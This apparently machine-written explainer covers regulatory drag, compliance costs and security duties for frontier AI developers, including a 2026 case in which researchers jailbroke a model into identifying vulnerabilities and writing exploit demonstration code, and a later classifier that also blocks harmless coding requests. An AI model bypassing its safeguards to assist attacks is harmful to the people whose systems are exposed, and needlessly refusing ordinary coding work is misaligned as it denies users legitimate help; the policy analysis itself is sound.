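# Regulatory drag and security obligations for frontier AI developers

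## What are regulatory drag and security obligations?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Regulatory drag is the added cost and slower development or release that rules and government review impose on such a company. Security obligations are legal or voluntary duties to protect a model from theft or tampering, to test it for dangerous abilities, or to limit access to it. These obligations cause some of the drag, but so do privacy and copyright law, and a developer would do part of the security work even if nobody required it.

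"Regulatory drag" is a term of debate and has no legal definition. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a looser phrase for the same thing, "overly burdensome regulation", and gives no test for when a burden becomes excessive. The word "drag" appears in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by a critic, the law professor Abiri (2025). Abiri's "low drag assumption" is the belief that safety oversight causes so much friction that a country must give it up to keep pace with its rivals. Abiri thinks this belief is mostly false. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* goes further and treats the talk of friction as a political attack on regulation. On the other side, the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* warns that early, detailed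 mandates impose costs that are hard to reverse, and recommends applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence comes in. Using the term already implies partly taking a side, so it helps to break it into parts that a reader can check separately.

### The five parts of drag

Abiri lists the mechanisms that industry advocates describe: compliance cost, delay in reaching the market, and researchers and capital leaving for more lenient countries. Such departures are more a reaction to drag than a part of it, and the list omits some of developers' complaints from 2026. A fuller breakdown of drag has five parts: compliance cost, release delay, uncertainty about what the government will allow, duplicated duties across jurisdictions, and limits on what a company may build or sell.

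**Compliance cost** is the money and staff time spent on meeting a rule and proving that it has been met. Record-keeping is one example. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI (six state bills, the EU's code of practice, one set of international commitments and a proposal from Anthropic). Under these, developers must generally keep their compliance documents for the life of the model plus five years, while the EU AI Act, the union's general AI law of 2024, requires ten. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance costs would be a small fraction of the cost of frontier development. It bases this on the scale of frontier spending rather than on measured compliance costs, and the argument does not apply to a small company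 that has to fill in the same forms.

**Release delay** is the time between a model being ready for release and customers getting access to it, when review or restriction causes the gap. Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. Abiri reports this case and adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardized. Baidu's delay was therefore probably longer because it went through the process early.

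**Uncertainty** can hold developers back even when no rule forbids a release. Apple delayed launching AI features in Europe in 2024 because it could not tell how regulators would treat them, according to *Innovation Can't Win*, a critical review of that year's rules. In the United States, the complaint in the summer of 2026 was that policy was improvised. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, saw "a real need for a formal process" and feared that companies would have to win a one-off licence for each release, The Next Web (2026) reported. Some industry representatives were afraid to ask the White House for clarity in case it responded with export controls.

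Commentators with opposite politics trace this uncertainty to missing law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency and complain that the government stretches laws written for other purposes and industries to cover AI. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and objects that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. If either is right, removing rules does not always remove drag. But according to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, adding procedure takes more time, makes the outcome less predictable and increases the legal burden, and housing developers faced with it sometimes build elsewhere.

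The evidence that a clear process can save time comes mostly from other industries. Abiri cites Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, whose "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial for new financial products, cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The firms in the sandbox had applied to join, so they may have been better prepared than other firms.

**Duplicated duties** arise when several governments ask for nearly the same thing in different forms. According to the CSIS comparison, if a serious cybersecurity breach counted as a reportable incident everywhere, the developer would have 72 hours to report it under New York's RAISE Act, five days under the EU's code of practice, and 15 days under California's S.B. 53. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem", after the tolls on shipping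 along the medieval Rhine. The usual proposed solution is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. McLaughlin's term somewhat overstates the current problem, because CSIS found the same four duties in all nine frameworks: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks, and reduce them. A company can reuse much of that work from one place to the next. The frameworks differ mainly in their deadlines and in which models they cover.

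**Limits on what a company may build or sell** differ from delays because better paperwork does not lift them. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI as an "unacceptable" risk. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of AI systems that developers abandoned or never began, lists such bans among the reasons, along with "regulatory flight", where an organisation chooses not to develop a technology in a strict region. A company may also remove features from a product to comply with the law. Meta, for example, withheld the image-reading abilities of its Llama 3 model from the EU, where they risked breaching privacy rules.

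### Three kinds of security obligation

The most basic duty is to protect the model weights and the research secrets behind them. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, outsiders soon built many derivative models on them. Research secrets are also worth stealing, and Abiri notes that a 2023 breach at OpenAI exposed internal details of its work. Every framework that CSIS compared requires this protection except Anthropic's proposal. The omission surprised the CSIS researchers because weights are so valuable to a developer.

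Strong protection slows research because it restricts staff access to what they are working on. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn that companies in a race may see security as a costly constraint, and cite former employees who described a lax approach driven by a wish not to lose speed. Yet a stolen model is also a commercial loss, so developers have their own reasons to invest in security. RAND grades protection from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of attacker it can withstand, and Mitch and colleagues doubt that market incentives will lead companies to defend against the most capable states.

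Developers also have a duty to test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Testing delays a finished model, when lost time hurts the developer most, and a bad result means more work before launch. But it lets the developer find faults before its customers or critics do. Government testers may also know things about attackers that a company does not.

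People disagree more about who should do the testing than about whether to do it. Legislators in New York and California included outside evaluation in drafts of their bills but later removed it, while Illinois kept it as a requirement in S.B. 315. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped write the EU's code of practice, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry representatives replied that mandatory outside evaluation went beyond what the EU AI Act requires.

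Controlling access after release means deciding who may use a model's strongest abilities, watching for misuse, and cutting off abusers. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a restricted release in April 2026, after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. A company that restricts access loses revenue from the customers it keeps out and spends money checking the rest. But restriction also spares the company blame for attacks carried out with its product, and lets chosen defenders repair their systems first. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control permanently, because it cannot recall copies that other people already run.

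Lawmakers have backed away from requiring a "kill switch," the harshest form of control. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to completely shut down a model and modified copies of it. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### From company policy to export control

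The same duty can be more or less binding on a developer. The least binding form is a policy that the company writes for itself. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all published security frameworks, and Mitch and colleagues found that these differ in how they assess abilities, in the thresholds that trigger more protection and in the controls they then require. Breaking the policy could damage the company's reputation, but the company can rewrite the policy.

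A voluntary agreement adds a second party. Six companies signed one with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Some voluntary arrangements put more pressure on companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the June 2026 order as "voluntary in form" but points to the classified benchmarks and government review period that come with it.

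Procurement conditions are terms a company must accept to win a government contract. The leverage they give the government is growing. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme in which federal agencies could use only models from developers that meet set security standards, similar to the rules agencies already follow for cloud computing services. The scheme would not affect developers willing to go without federal business.

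A statute removes that choice for every company it covers, so it matters which companies those are. S.B. 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. The strictest tier of the EU AI Act begins at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth as much computation, and has no revenue test. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the higher threshold and around fifteen between the two thresholds, so the European tier covered about six times as many. Both counts are probably too low, because developers disclose little about how they train their newest models.

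Export control is the least selective of these measures. It can bar whole classes of people from a product already on sale. For example, a federal directive of 12 June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

Mitch and colleagues rate statutory standards highest for both the security they would achieve and the burden they would place on industry, and self-regulation lowest for both. These ratings are judgments based on other regulated fields, such as nuclear power and chemicals, and on 17 interviews.

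Four public bodies matter throughout:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides under the June 2026 order which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
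- The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, gives the British government in-house expertise on advanced models and has no regulator's powers.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can place a smaller model in the strictest tier if it judges the risk high enough.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The center tests AI models, and its remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, also includes guarding against a foreign source of regulatory drag, "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

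### Who bears the cost

The developer bears most of the drag, but much of the harm from a stolen or misused model would fall on others, such as a hospital whose computers stop working or the victims of a weapon the model helped design. The state laws define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and these losses would fall mostly outside the company.

For example, suppose a security measure costs a developer $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $600 million, the measure saves it an expected $30 million a year, so a company that counts only its own losses will not buy it. If the same theft would also do $5 billion of harm to others, the measure saves them an expected $250 million a year, which makes it well worth its cost to society as a whole. Economists call such outside harm an externality.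 A government can deal with it by requiring the measure, making the company liable for the damage, or paying for part of the protection.

Competition widens the gap. Mitch and colleagues observe that a developer has even less reason to invest in security if it believes its rivals are not doing so, because the investment would slow it down relative to them.

Regulatory drag also affects people outside the AI companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, suggests that most of the economic value of frontier AI may go to its users rather than the companies that build it. If so, a needless delay hurts users more than the developer, and strict rules in one mid-sized country could deny its citizens the benefits while doing little to lower the risk worldwide.

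The result in the example depends heavily on the $5 billion figure, and nobody knows the true number. Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little precedent for a security lapse at a private AI company causing serious harm to society, unlike in nuclear energy or electric power. People who expect a catastrophe will accept far more drag to prevent it than people who expect ordinary software trouble.

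## How much does compliance cost a frontier developer?

Complying with requirements for evaluations and paperwork probably costs a frontier developer less than 1% of what it spends on a model. This estimate is rough because it comes from an advocacy group and concerns a draft law. The most quoted figures are far higher, at up to €400,000 per system and up to 17% of development cost, but they come from a European study, completed in April 2021, that covered ordinary commercial AI products rather than frontier developers.

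### Where the €400,000 and 17% figures come from

The European Commission ordered *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) to support its proposal for the AI Act. The study estimates the yearly cost of meeting five proposed requirements for a reference case, a custom AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The requirements cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy. The study splits them into office tasks, such as checking data and holding meetings, and uses the German government's standard tables to estimate the time for each. The tasks come to about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €5,000 for security testing, €500 for extra data, and €12,800 for a fifth of one employee's time brings the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development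 cost.

The percentage is a yearly compliance cost divided by a one-off development cost. It is also calculated for a company that had done none of the required work before the law took effect. Renda and colleagues expected existing good practice and experience with the rules to lower the compliance cost by about 36% by 2025, which would reduce the percentage from 17% to 11%.

Other choices made the estimate too low. Industry experts at the study's workshops objected that AI specialists earn more than €32 an hour, but the researchers kept that rate because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector. They excluded the cost of hiring outside lawyers and of reaching the market late. They also counted certification separately. An examination by an outside body would add €16,800 to €23,000 per system, or 10% to 14% of the development cost.

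The €400,000 figure comes from an estimate for medical devices. Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, estimated what a company with 100 employees and no quality management system (documented procedures for designing and checking products) would pay to bring one device to the EU market. Renda and colleagues applied these numbers to AI. Setting up the procedures, paying for audits and getting the first product approved would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year, so a company would pay at most €401,450 in the first year. Six of the 11 workshop participants who responded thought these estimates were the most realistic.

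Only €13,000 to €37,500 of the €400,000 is specific to the product. The rest pays for procedures and staff that the company can use again, so €400,000 per system is too high for any company that makes more than one.

Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, popularized both that total and a cost of up to €400,000 for a typical small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, rejected this reading of it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that Mueller had probably multiplied all investment in AI by 17%, although the main duties would cover only "high-risk" uses, which CEPS put at 10% of systems. CEPS's own yearly totals for the EU from 2021 to 2025, which include certification and allow for existing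 good practice, add up to about €4.4 billion, a seventh of Mueller's figure.

CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was weaker. It suggested that Mueller had probably added two of its numbers together, but the same sum appears in the study. A better objection is that Mueller's report, according to Tech Monitor, applied the figure to businesses with up to 50 employees, while the study's highest estimate for a firm of 50 was €319,000. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson identified another source of confusion. The Commission's official impact assessment is separate from the study behind it and excludes some costs that the study counted. They thought Mueller's think tank had missed this.

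Two later papers give these numbers without their original conditions, the 100-person company and the €170,000 product. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives €400,000 as the upper cost for some "AI systems and models", and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) puts the cost of the AI Act at up to 17% of a system's total expense.

Newer estimates for high-risk systems are no lower. In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, cites €320,000 to €600,000 for a 50-person company in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The lower figure almost matches the 2021 estimate for a firm of that size. A small maker of medical software may well face costs on this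 scale, which are serious for such a company.

### Why these figures do not fit frontier models

The AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" based on what it is for. In education, for example, the category covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place. A frontier model has no single purpose, and the Act regulates its developer under separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain those rules. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would apply only to products sold to end users and would place no direct duties on companies further up the supply chain, such as frontier developers.

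The method also fails at this scale because it treats compliance cost as proportional to the value of the system. A €340,000 product counts as two units and costs twice as much to make compliant as a €170,000 one. By that rule, a €1 billion model is 5,882 units. At 343 hours of office work plus a fifth of an employee for each unit, its developer would need about 2,200 full-time staff to handle compliance for one model. But a developer writes one safety framework whatever the model's size, and the technical documentation doesn't grow in proportion to the model's value.

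### Estimates for frontier developers themselves

Few estimates cover compliance costs at frontier scale. The most direct is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy. It covers Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were the strictest version then under negotiation.

The Future Society assumed that a developer would add a team of five to evaluate each model, for three months if the model was trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and up to about five months if it was larger. Two of the five would be researchers earning about €425,000 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement. That is nearly seven times the yearly pay implied by the Commission study's €32 an hour. The developer would also pay an outside evaluator, pay again after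 failing the first evaluation, and spend a flat €360,000 on documentation and quality management.

| Training computation (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
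| 10<sup>26</sup> | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Between the smallest model and the largest, investment grows 33-fold and compliance cost grows about 1.7-fold, which is why the share falls so steeply.

The Future Society wrote the memo to persuade negotiators to adopt stricter rules, and it describes its calculations as back-of-the-envelope. Two of its choices lower the percentages. It charges the full price of the chips to a single model, though a developer can reuse them for the next one. It also leaves out work that developers were already doing, such as red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave. Even if compliance for the largest model cost ten times the estimate, it would come to €14 million, or 0.7% of the investment.

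A more serious gap is that none of the memo's three cost items covers protecting a model's weights from theft, even though Article 28b required an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Defending weights against a capable state could cost far more than evaluating and documenting the model, so the table is a guide only to the cost of testing and paperwork.

Official documents give little information about what developers pay. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, does not estimate the cost. It says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports.

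The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of S.B. 53 covers costs to the state. Running CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill proposed, could cost the University of California an "unknown but potentially significant amount", and handling whistleblower complaints could do the same for the Labor Commissioner. These public costs don't indicate what OpenAI or Anthropic would spend on compliance.

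Some of a developer's costs under S.B. 53 are easy to identify, even without a dollar figure. The law gives a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent threat, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. A company therefore needs people on call at all times, however rare such incidents are. New York's RAISE Act overlaps with S.B. 53, so a fair estimate of the New York law's cost would count only what a developer does not already do for California.

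A developer's own count of compliance staff would be better evidence than any of these estimates, but only if it separated the people whom the law requires from those the company would employ anyway. That distinction is hard to make, and it was central to the dispute over the 2021 figures. The Commission argued that companies already make their systems accurate and robust to sell them. Mueller answered that, if so, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission's spokesperson replied that the public's safety and rights could not depend on companies' good will.

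A law requiring tests costs a developer little and changes little about what it does if the developer already tests its models thoroughly, and this applies especially at the frontier. The law matters mainly for a careless competitor, or for the same developer in a year when money is short, and in those cases it adds a real cost.

### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

Suppose that complying with a rule costs €400,000 whatever the size of the project. That is 0.04% of the budget for a developer with a €1 billion programme, but 20% for a start-up with €2 million.

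Most real rules combine a fixed cost with a cost that grows with the project. If *F* is the fixed cost, *B* the budget and *v* the proportional part, then

compliance share = *F*/*B* + *v*

If *F* is €400,000 and *v* is 1%, the frontier developer spends 1.04% of its budget on compliance and the start-up spends 21%. Halving the fixed cost lowers the start-up's share to 11%, but the developer's only to 1.02%. Doubling the proportional cost nearly doubles the developer's share, to 2.04%, but raises the start-up's only to 22%.

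A debate about the cost of AI regulation will therefore reach the wrong conclusions if it treats small firms and frontier developers alike. A small firm's problem is that the fixed cost may keep it out of the market. The 2021 study offers some evidence of this, since a company of 50 people would pay about 80% as much as a company of 100, and some of the businesses interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Lawmakers can solve much of this problem by exempting small firms, as S.B. 53 does with its revenue threshold. Such an exemption doesn't help a frontier developer, whose burden depends almost entirely on the costs that grow with its work.

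Compliance costs can become large even for rich companies. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects examples from older industries. The bank HSBC estimated around 2015 that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year complying with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of its US business's operating budget. Quality-control requirements account for an estimated 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its steel. These costs grow with the business, because a larger bank has more customers and transactions to check and a nuclear builder with more projects has more materials to certify.

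Most of the duties whose costs The Future Society estimated apply once per model, and a developer releases only a few frontier models a year. A duty to verify every customer, or to screen every request for signs of misuse, would be more like banking regulation, with costs that grow as the business does. So would security rules that slow down every researcher every day. If frontier regulation becomes expensive, duties like these will probably be the reason.

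A frontier developer may also give up more than it pays in salaries. O'Keefe and Frazier define the opportunity cost of a rule as the difference between what a firm's resources would have earned in their best use and what they earn when spent on compliance. The Future Society estimates that two senior researchers cost about €212,000 for three months. If they would otherwise have fixed a problem that was holding up a large training run, the developer loses much more than that, and no standard table of office tasks would show the loss.

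### What economists have measured

Studies of older regulations can show how firms respond to costs like these. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) examines French labour law, which places many extra duties on companies when they reach 50 employees. Using administrative records and patents, the paper finds that the share of innovating firms drops sharply just below that threshold. Firms just below it also respond less to new demand for their products, apparently because growing would take them past 50 employees. The paper estimates that the rules work like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and lower innovation across the French economy by roughly 5%. The loss fell on incremental inventions, with little sign of an effect on radical ones.

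Frontier developers are far too large to stay below a 50-employee threshold, so the 5% figure does not apply to them. But a developer approaching a limit on revenue or training computation might also stop just short of it, because crossing it would trigger the full set of duties.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is a closer comparison because it covers digital products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the market, and launches of new ones fell by half. The study mostly compares the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the store could explain part of the fall. Many apps earn almost nothing, so a modest fixed cost is enough to drive them out of the market. Compliance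 costs could do the same to small AI applications, but the study is very weak evidence about a company that spends billions on training.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) had a better comparison group. It used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American firms, a response consistent with a 20% rise in the cost of data. The law acted as a proportional cost, and established firms used less of the input that had become more expensive. The same could happen to frontier developers under a rule that raised the price of training data or computing power, but a rule that requires a published safety framework raises neither price.

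None of these estimates accounts for the harm the rules prevented, so even the strongest can show only that regulation has a cost. That cost is hard to measure even years after a law takes effect. Renda and colleagues gathered surveys on what small and mid-sized firms had spent to comply with the GDPR. In an Irish survey, nine out of ten had spent €5,000. In another, 74% had spent more than $100,000. Since estimates for a law already in force differ twentyfold, forecasts for frontier AI should have wide margins of error.

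### Will AI make compliance cheap?

Much compliance work consists of reading, testing and writing, which AI systems do increasingly well. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, argue that AI will be able to evaluate other AI systems, compile reports on the results, watch for incidents and notify regulators. The cost of regulating models should therefore fall as they improve. That would ease the usual dilemma, in which early rules stifle a technology and late ones fail to prevent harm.

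They propose to write this into law with an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once AI tools could bring the cost of complying with it below a set level. A legislature could agree on the duties now but not impose them until compliance is cheaper. Small companies would gain the most, because automation mainly lowers the fixed cost. In the earlier example, cutting *F* from €400,000 to €40,000 would reduce the start-up's burden from 21% of its budget to 3%, and the frontier developer's from 1.04% to just over 1%.

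Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero*. He expects automation to bring compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no burden. O'Keefe and Frazier think the costs that software cannot remove will be larger than Ohm expects. They also point out that low costs in the future do not settle whether to regulate in the meantime, while compliance is still expensive. In LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their argument, they concede that nobody can say when automation will arrive or how fast costs will fall.

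The costs that remain after AI automates the paperwork matter most to a frontier developer. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive ones, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. AI can write up a failed safety test in minutes, but the developer still has to fix the model or hold it back. The developer also still has to pay for guards, secure buildings and limits on access to the weights.

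Automated checks can also be wrong. Marino and Lane favour automation and think that people will soon be unable to keep up with large, constantly changing AI systems by hand. They describe an "Inspector" program that compares a system with the law and a "Mechanic" program that repairs whatever the Inspector finds, running in a loop until the system passes. If the Inspector lacks a relevant fact, it may pass a system that breaks the law, and the Mechanic will then leave the fault in place. Some of these facts, such as where training data originated, come from outside suppliers, and verifying them without direct access to the data is still unsolved. People would therefore have to review the Inspector's results, which adds to the cost of compliance.

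If a rule on dangerous abilities takes effect only once AI tools can handle the compliance work cheaply, a model could become able to help with a serious cyberattack before the rule applies to it. Someone also has to decide when that trigger has been met. Frontier developers will know most about what the tools can do, but they have a financial interest in the answer.

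## What does a delayed release cost?

Even if AI made compliance free, a developer would still lose sales whenever the government delayed a finished model, and it might lose part of its lead over rivals. The clearest cases date from June 2026, when the US government held back Anthropic's newest models for 18 days and OpenAI's for 13. For a model that earns $10 billion a year, an 18-day delay would cost roughly $100 million to $500 million in sales. The delay would harm research much less, provided the company's own staff could keep using the model.

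### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

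Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. The government learned of their report. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The source said the officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. An administration official told Axios that the government had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

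Anthropic received the formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The order also applied inside the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

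Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the legal site Lawfare, call this the first American use of export controls on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. It also stretched existing practice, since foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 only. Approved organisations and their foreign employees could use it again, as could Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off the market, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

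OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for around 20 companies, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked for a staggered release so that the government could test the model first. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

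The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of officials approving individual customers, though it may be an accurate account of the law.

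### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration attack. If so, attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report from other models while Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic also distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

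Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration reluctantly imposed controls only after that (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after officials spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

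Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers tried. An official who saw one hole in the safeguards three days after launch could reasonably fear others. But the government's case also has a weakness. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

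Officials gave reporters other reasons for the restriction. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official linked it to the time the government needed to harden its own national security systems, perhaps a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group or how. These concerns call for different remedies, because a better classifier can block a jailbreak but can't secure government systems or stop an intruder who already has access to the version with fewer safeguards.

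### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's visible remedy for the jailbreak was to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some of the disruption to customers continued after the model returned.

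In his letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW.

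Anthropic's own promises are more specific. It said it would give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests, promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Such a scale might have shortened the June dispute, because the two sides had no agreed way to judge whether one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

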